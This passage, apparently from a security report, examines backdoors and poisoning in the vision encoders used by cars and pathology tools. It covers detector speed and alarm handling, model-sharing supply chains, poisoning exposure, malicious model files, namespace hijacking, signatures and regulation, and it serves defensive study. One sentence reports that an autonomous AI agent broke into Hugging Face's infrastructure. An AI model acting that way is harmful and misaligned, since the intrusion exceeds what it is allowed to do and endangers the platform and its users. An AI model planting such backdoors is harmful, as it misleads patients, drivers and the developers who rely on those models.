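Speed also limits these methods. BackdoorIDS took 0.2 seconds to screen an image with a CLIP encoder on one graphics card, which is six times too slow to screen every frame from a camera running at 30 frames per second. At that rate, a slide of 10,000 tiles would take about 33 minutes. DeDe took about half as long per image. With LLaVA, BackdoorIDS needed 3.2 seconds per image, although LLaVA itself took almost ten. The Platonic method runs every image through the trusted encoders as well as the suspect one. Purification then adds dozens of runs of the repair network, and cutting these to a few made it unreliable against Noisy Alignment.

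### After an alarm in a car

A single alarm should have only a mild effect, because a car can't brake hard a thousand times an hour or discard a flagged frame that may show a pedestrian. The planner could give less weight to the suspect encoder's output for that frame and rely on radar, LiDAR or a separately trained encoder. If alarms continue, the car could slow gradually and, if necessary, stop in a safe place.

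Waiting for five alarms in a row takes about 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.3 metres. An unusual scene that causes one false alarm will probably cause several, so five in a row are probably more common than they would be if false alarms were independent. At a 1% rate, five independent false alarms in a row would almost never happen. An attacker could also set off alarms by putting up an odd-looking object, so the car's fallback has to be safe.

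### After an alarm on a slide

A hospital has more time than a self-driving car to check a suspicious input. It can withhold the model's result, run the slide through another encoder and ask a pathologist to examine the tissue without seeing the model's answer. But at a 1% false-positive rate per tile, practically every slide would trigger at least one alarm, so the hospital needs a rule for which alarms to act on.

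To catch a false tumour, a screening method could check only the tiles that most influence the result. If it checked 20 tiles per slide, a false-positive rate of 1% per tile would flag about 18% of clean slides. Reviewing those slides would still be a lot of extra work, but it might be manageable.

This rule would miss a hidden tumour, because tiles that the trigger makes look healthy lose their influence. The total number of alarms is more useful here. In the earlier example, an attacker had to change 99 of 100 tumour tiles to hide the tumour. A detector that finds 95% of the changed tiles would give about 193 alarms on the slide instead of the usual 100. If false alarms were independent, the usual number would vary by only about 10 between slides, so 193 would stand out. But folds in the tissue or pen marks could cause clusters of false alarms and make the number vary much more, so the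 hospital would have to measure this variation on its own clean slides before setting a limit.

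## Records of model sharing, incidents and rules

The number of products a backdoored encoder could affect depends on how many developers build on it. Public records show that researchers use several encoders heavily, but the records rarely identify which encoder a medical device or a car contains.

### Downloads and copies

Most of the encoders in the earlier experiments are available on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 2 million public models, of which the 200 most popular accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. About half of all the models had fewer than 200 total downloads each. An attacker who altered a popular encoder would therefore reach far more users than one who published a new model.

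Pathology encoders are downloaded often for such specialised tools. UNI had 99,860 downloads in the month before 2 July 2026, according to Mahmood Lab's *Model Card for UNI*, and GigaPath had 70,253 in a month, according to the Prov-GigaPath model card. General encoders are downloaded even more. In September 2025, Hugging Face listed eleven versions of DINOv3, Meta's successor to DINOv2, with a combined total of about a million monthly downloads.

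Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. A program that fetches the model each time it runs can add thousands of downloads, while a single download can serve a whole university. Unity's *DINO v2* describes a copy of DINOv2 that a computing cluster in Massachusetts keeps for all its users. Encoders are also available on other sites, such as Microsoft's model catalogue, where Microsoft Foundry's *Virchow2* lists a pathology encoder by the company Paige.

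Some users download models from third parties. For example, eugenehp's *UNI2-h (RLX staging)* is a converted version of UNI's successor and had 6,278 downloads in a month. It credits Mahmood Lab and links to the original, and nothing suggests that anyone altered the weights, but its users have to trust eugenehp as well as the developer. One copy of DINOv3 on Hugging Face is a duplicate of another user's duplicate.

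### Models built on other models

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and drew family trees that connect fine-tuned models to the ones they started from. The trees vary widely in size and structure.

In an example from pathology, Usuyama, Valanarasu and colleagues (*GigaPath-Flash and GigaTIME-Flash*, 2026) trained a small encoder to imitate GigaPath's billion-parameter tile encoder. They then copied the small encoder into GigaTIME-Flash, which predicts maps of 21 markers, mostly proteins, from a routinely stained tile.

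A backdoor would probably be more likely to survive the second step than the first. The first step is distillation, which nearly eliminated the backdoor when Saha and colleagues tried it with clean images. In the second step, the developers kept the copied weights and trained only LoRA adapters and a decoder. Poison-then-Hide survived LoRA in one test, so a backdoor already in the small encoder would have a better chance of reaching GigaTIME-Flash. There is no evidence of a backdoor in either model.

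Other research models use the original encoders directly. Paige's *Model card for PRISM2-survival* describes a slide-level model that takes tile embeddings from Virchow2, and one version of Hugging Face's *HistoMethyl* uses GigaPath to process images.

### Where the training images came from

The main pathology encoders learned mostly from hospital archives, and their developers release them for research.

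| Encoder | Training images | Terms of use |
|---|---|---|
| UNI | 100,402 slides from two Boston hospitals and a public tissue collection | Non-commercial research; other uses need approval |
| UNI2-h | More than 350,000 slides from Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group | Non-commercial |
| Virchow | About 1.5 million slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer centre | Commercial use allowed, but not intended for diagnosis |
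| Virchow2 | About 3.1 million slides from institutions in several parts of the world | Academic research only; clinical use forbidden |
| GigaPath | 171,189 slides from Providence, a US hospital network | Commercial use allowed, but not intended for any deployed use |
| PLIP | 208,414 images with text from Twitter and other websites | Open release |

The figures for UNI2-h come from Mahmood Lab's *UNI2-h*. According to the review *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology diagnosis and analysis*, Virchow's slides came from 119,629 patients and Virchow2's from 225,401.

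Mahmood Lab kept the large public slide collections out of UNI's training data so that researchers could test UNI on slides it had not been trained on.

PLIP was much more exposed to data poisoning than the encoders trained on hospital archives. According to *Leveraging medical Twitter to build a visual-language foundation model for pathology*, its training data came from images and descriptions that clinicians had shared on public forums. The developers collected 243,375 images through pathology hashtags, which anyone could have used, added others from the web dataset LAION, and filtered them all for quality (CREATIS Myriad, 2023). The 300 poisoned pairs that planted a backdoor in the experiment by Carlini and Terzis would make up only 0.14% of PLIP's training set. PLIP was also fine-tuned from CLIP, so it could have inherited any backdoor in CLIP.

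General encoders rely even more on public images. Oquab and colleagues (2023) selected DINOv2's 142 million training images from a much larger pool of web images, and Meta drew DINOv3's 1.7 billion from public Instagram posts. Meta's main new source for SAM2 was about 51,000 videos recorded by crowdworkers.

UNI, Virchow and GigaPath were all trained with the DINOv2 method, but they don't necessarily contain weights from Meta's released DINOv2 encoder. A backdoor in that encoder could reach them only if their developers had started training from it.

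### Authorised pathology products

In *AI/ML in Digital Pathology and the Software-as-an-IVD Paradigm* (2026), the medical software consultancy Innolitics counted 51 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in pathology and related fields, and classed only seven of them as algorithms for whole slides.

Innolitics' *AI in the Pathology Lab* describes four products that the FDA authorised between 2021 and 2025. Paige Prostate and Galen Second Read help find prostate cancer, ArteraAI Prostate predicts how the disease will develop, and Genius Cervical AI screens cervical cells. The FDA has since authorised ArteraAI Breast, another prognostic product (Discoveries in Health Policy, 2026).

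No public record appears to show that any authorised product uses UNI, Virchow, GigaPath or PLIP. The first version of Paige Prostate can't have used them, because the FDA authorised it in 2021, before their release. Esteva and colleagues (2022), who published research behind ArteraAI's prostate test, trained their own encoder on slides from clinical trials. They used MoCo v2, one of the training methods that Saha and colleagues attacked. To repeat that attack, however, an attacker would have needed access to the trial slides.

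Paige is the company most likely to use Virchow in a product, since it helped develop the encoder and doesn't depend on the public licence. Its PanCancer Detect, which looks for cancer in several organs, received a breakthrough designation from the FDA in 2025, according to Awesome Capital's *From Pixels to Prescriptions* (2026). The designation speeds up contact with the agency but isn't permission to sell the product. Paige encourages other companies to tell users when a product contains Virchow, but doesn't require it. Paige's terms for Virchow2 prohibit all clinical use.

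Some laboratories already run patient tests using foundation models that the FDA has not authorised. LabMedica's *AI Pathology Test Receives FDA Breakthrough for Bladder Cancer Risk Stratification* describes tests by Valar Labs that apply the company's own foundation models to routine slides. These are laboratory-developed tests, which a laboratory designs and runs itself. The FDA planned to regulate such tests as devices, but a federal court in Texas struck down the rule in March 2025.

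An authorisation can also cover less than its name suggests. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) records the clearance of Concentriq AP-Dx, a platform for viewing and managing slide images. The clearance doesn't cover every diagnostic model a hospital might run alongside the platform.

High scores in research don't show that an encoder is ready for clinical use. The review *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* found that none of the main pathology foundation models it compared had undergone independent external validation for bladder cancer.

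### Open models in cars

Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from the US company comma.ai, is the clearest example of a public driving model on real roads. Owners install it themselves in more than 300 supported car models, and the driver must supervise it. Its developers train and publish the driving model, so an altered release could affect many cars at once. The use of openpilot doesn't show that any car contains DINOv2 or SAM2.

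In January 2026, NVIDIA released Alpamayo, an open model that takes camera images and produces a written explanation and a path for the car. NVIDIA presents it mainly as a large teacher model that developers can distil into smaller models for vehicles. NVIDIA also announced that a Mercedes-Benz CLA would be the first passenger car to feature Alpamayo, but did not make clear whether the car would run the released weights or a model derived from them.

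Car companies seldom disclose which pretrained weights, if any, their camera models started from. They can also use open models outside the car, to label training data. If a company used a backdoored SAM2 to outline pedestrians in its training footage, the wrong outlines could become false labels for another model.

### Malicious code and hijacked names

Most attacks that security companies have found on model-sharing sites involve ordinary malicious software. Pickle, an older file format for model weights, can contain code that runs when someone loads the file. In February 2024, the security company JFrog reported about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, including one that gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer. In 2025, ReversingLabs found two more, whose creators had deliberately damaged the files so that a scanner failed to read them. The malicious code still ran before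 loading stopped.

Protect AI, which scans models for Hugging Face, reported in April 2025 that it had found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Many suspicious files are harmless, so this isn't a count of attacks.

Security companies often call such code a backdoor because it lets an attacker into the computer, but it has little in common with a backdoor in a model's weights.

| | Code that runs on loading | Backdoor in the weights |
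|---|---|---|
| Activation | A user loads the file | An input contains the trigger |
| Usual harm | Stolen data or control of the computer | A wrong answer from the model |
| Malware scan | May recognise the code | Sees only ordinary numbers |
| Conversion to a format without code | Removes it | Preserves it |

The safetensors format stores weights without executable code. PLIP's repository, vinid's *plip*, offers both a pickle file and a safetensors copy. Loading the safetensors copy avoids the risk of running malicious code from the pickle file, but the weights are the same, including any backdoor in them.

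Hugging Face's automated conversion service added the safetensors copy of PLIP. In 2024, the security company HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could have taken over this service and submitted altered models under its name. HiddenLayer didn't report an attack on PLIP.

Account names can also mislead users. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, researchers at Palo Alto Networks (2025) registered the names of deleted Hugging Face accounts and uploaded their own models under the old addresses. Google's and Microsoft's cloud services still offered models from these addresses, and the researchers ran their own code on both. The same method could deliver altered weights without any malicious code.

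An attacker with a stolen password or access token can use a developer's real account instead of imitating it. In 2023, Lasso Security reported finding hundreds of exposed tokens with permission to change files on Hugging Face, including some for the accounts of well-known model developers.

In 2023, Mithril Security edited a public language model to give a false answer about the first person on the moon, and uploaded it under a name one letter different from the real developer's. The edited model's accuracy on a standard test differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points. The change had no separate trigger pattern and the model didn't process images, but the experiment showed how easily someone could publish plausible altered weights.

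In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, but the company was still assessing whether the attack had affected partner or customer data.

### No confirmed case in a deployed system

There appears to be no public report of a confirmed backdoor in the weights of a deployed driving or pathology system. This is weak evidence that none exists, because investigators would have little reason to look for one. A missed tumour or late braking has many ordinary explanations, and if the trigger has never appeared in use, the backdoor has caused no failure for anyone to investigate.

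Suppose that a system has a probability $p$ of containing a backdoor, and that a backdoor would lead to a public report with probability $r$. If nobody reports one, the probability becomes

$$p' = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r)+(1-p)}.$$

With $p=1\%$ and $r=5\%$, the absence of a report lowers the probability of a backdoor only to 0.95%. If 90% of backdoors led to a report, it would fall to about 0.1%. Nobody knows the value of $r$, but it is probably low, since detection methods failed in earlier experiments.

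Incident databases would do little to reveal backdoors. The FDA collects reports of harm from medical devices, and the US road safety agency, NHTSA, collects reports of crashes involving automated driving. These reports describe what happened to people or vehicles, but finding a backdoor would require someone to save the input, obtain the model's exact weights and test whether an object in the scene had caused the error.

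### Checksums, signatures and component lists

A developer can sign a model file's checksum, or hash, with a secret key, which makes the model harder to replace. Users can then check the signature with the matching public key. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a tool for signing and checking models this way.

For example, suppose a laboratory trains an encoder on slides from 30 hospitals, and an attacker has poisoned the slides from one of them. The laboratory doesn't notice and signs the finished weights $w$:

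$$\sigma = \operatorname{Sign}_{\text{secret key}}(H(w)),$$

where $H$ is the hash function. Another hospital downloads the file and checks the signature $\sigma$. The check confirms that the laboratory released this file and that nobody has changed it since. The backdoor passes the check because it was already in $w$ when the laboratory signed it. If an attacker had altered the weights later, the hash would no longer match and the check would fail.

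The user also needs to know whose key to trust, because an attacker who registers an abandoned account name can sign an altered model with a new key, and the signature will be valid for that key. A converted model can have a different hash from the original even if every weight is the same, so to check the safetensors version of UNI2-h from the third-party account, a user would have to compare its weights with those in Mahmood Lab's file.

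A software bill of materials is a list of a product's components. Newer formats can include models and datasets as well as libraries. If researchers discovered a backdoor in an encoder, a company could search its lists for products that use that encoder. For this to work, the list has to record each component's exact version and hash, and the models it was derived from. For instance, a product with GigaPath-Flash should also list GigaPath, even though it doesn't contain GigaPath's weights.

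### What the rules require

None of the main European, US or UN rules for these products explicitly requires a test for backdoors in model weights.

| Rule | Date | Relevance to backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in medical devices | Names data poisoning and model poisoning; applies to vehicles only indirectly |
| US device law, section 524B | 29 March 2023 | Requires cybersecurity measures and a software component list |
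| UN Regulation 155 | In the EU, July 2022 for new vehicle types and July 2024 for all new vehicles | Requires manufacturers to manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers |

Article 15, which comes closest to naming the problem, requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoned training data and manipulated ["pre-trained components used in training"], which include altered encoders. The law leaves the choice of measures to the developer and to technical standards, so an assessor could ask for an encoder test but does not have to.

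These duties don't apply yet. An amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in regulated products, which includes most diagnostic pathology software. In December 2025, the European Commission had also proposed moving medical devices to the same part of the law as vehicles, where Article 15 doesn't apply directly.

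For cars, the AI Act only instructs the Commission to take its high-risk requirements into account when writing future vehicle rules. Carmakers therefore don't have to comply with Article 15 directly.

The Act also requires little of those who publish encoders. A supplier normally has to give the maker of a high-risk system the information it needs, but the law exempts suppliers of free and open-source components unless the components are general-purpose AI models. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines use that term for large models that generate text, speech, images or video. An encoder that produces only embeddings would usually not qualify, so the company that builds the product is mainly responsible for checking it.

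In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. A manufacturer must plan for newly discovered vulnerabilities, give reasonable assurance that the device is secure, and submit a list of software components. The law mentions commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software but not model weights, so a manufacturer might list the program that runs the encoder and leave out the encoder itself.

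FDA guidance from June 2025 recommends security tests, such as trying to break into a device or sending it malformed inputs. These tests can expose faulty code, but a random malformed image is unlikely to contain an attacker's trigger. Draft guidance on AI devices from January 2025 lists data poisoning as a threat. Neither document requires any particular backdoor test.

The authorisation of ArteraAI Breast includes a predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer make agreed changes without a new application. Innolitics cites adding support for more scanners as an example of such a change. If a plan allowed retraining, the FDA's cybersecurity rules would not specifically require a new backdoor check afterwards.

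Regulation 155 requires carmakers to run a certified cybersecurity management system and assess risks across a vehicle's whole life. Its list of threats includes supplied hardware or software designed to enable an attack. A backdoored encoder fits this description, although the regulation doesn't mention machine learning. Manufacturers must test whether their protective measures work and report to the approval authority at least once a year. Regulation 156 requires them to protect software updates against tampering, which helps prevent attackers from replacing the weights later but doesn't protect against a backdoor introduced during training.

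The UN rules for automated driving add tests of vehicle behaviour. Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without constant supervision, at up to 130 km/h, and relies on Regulation 155 for cybersecurity. Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers systems that assist a driver who remains responsible. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving systems in general, which combines road and track tests with a documented safety case and monitoring after sale. Driving tests can show how a car handles traffic, but they won't reveal a backdoor unless the trigger is present.

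The United States doesn't apply these UN regulations. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and NHTSA's cybersecurity advice is voluntary. Starting with model year 2027, a Commerce Department rule restricts automated-driving software with links to China or Russia, based on who developed or supplied it. The rule doesn't require manufacturers to examine how the software's models behave.
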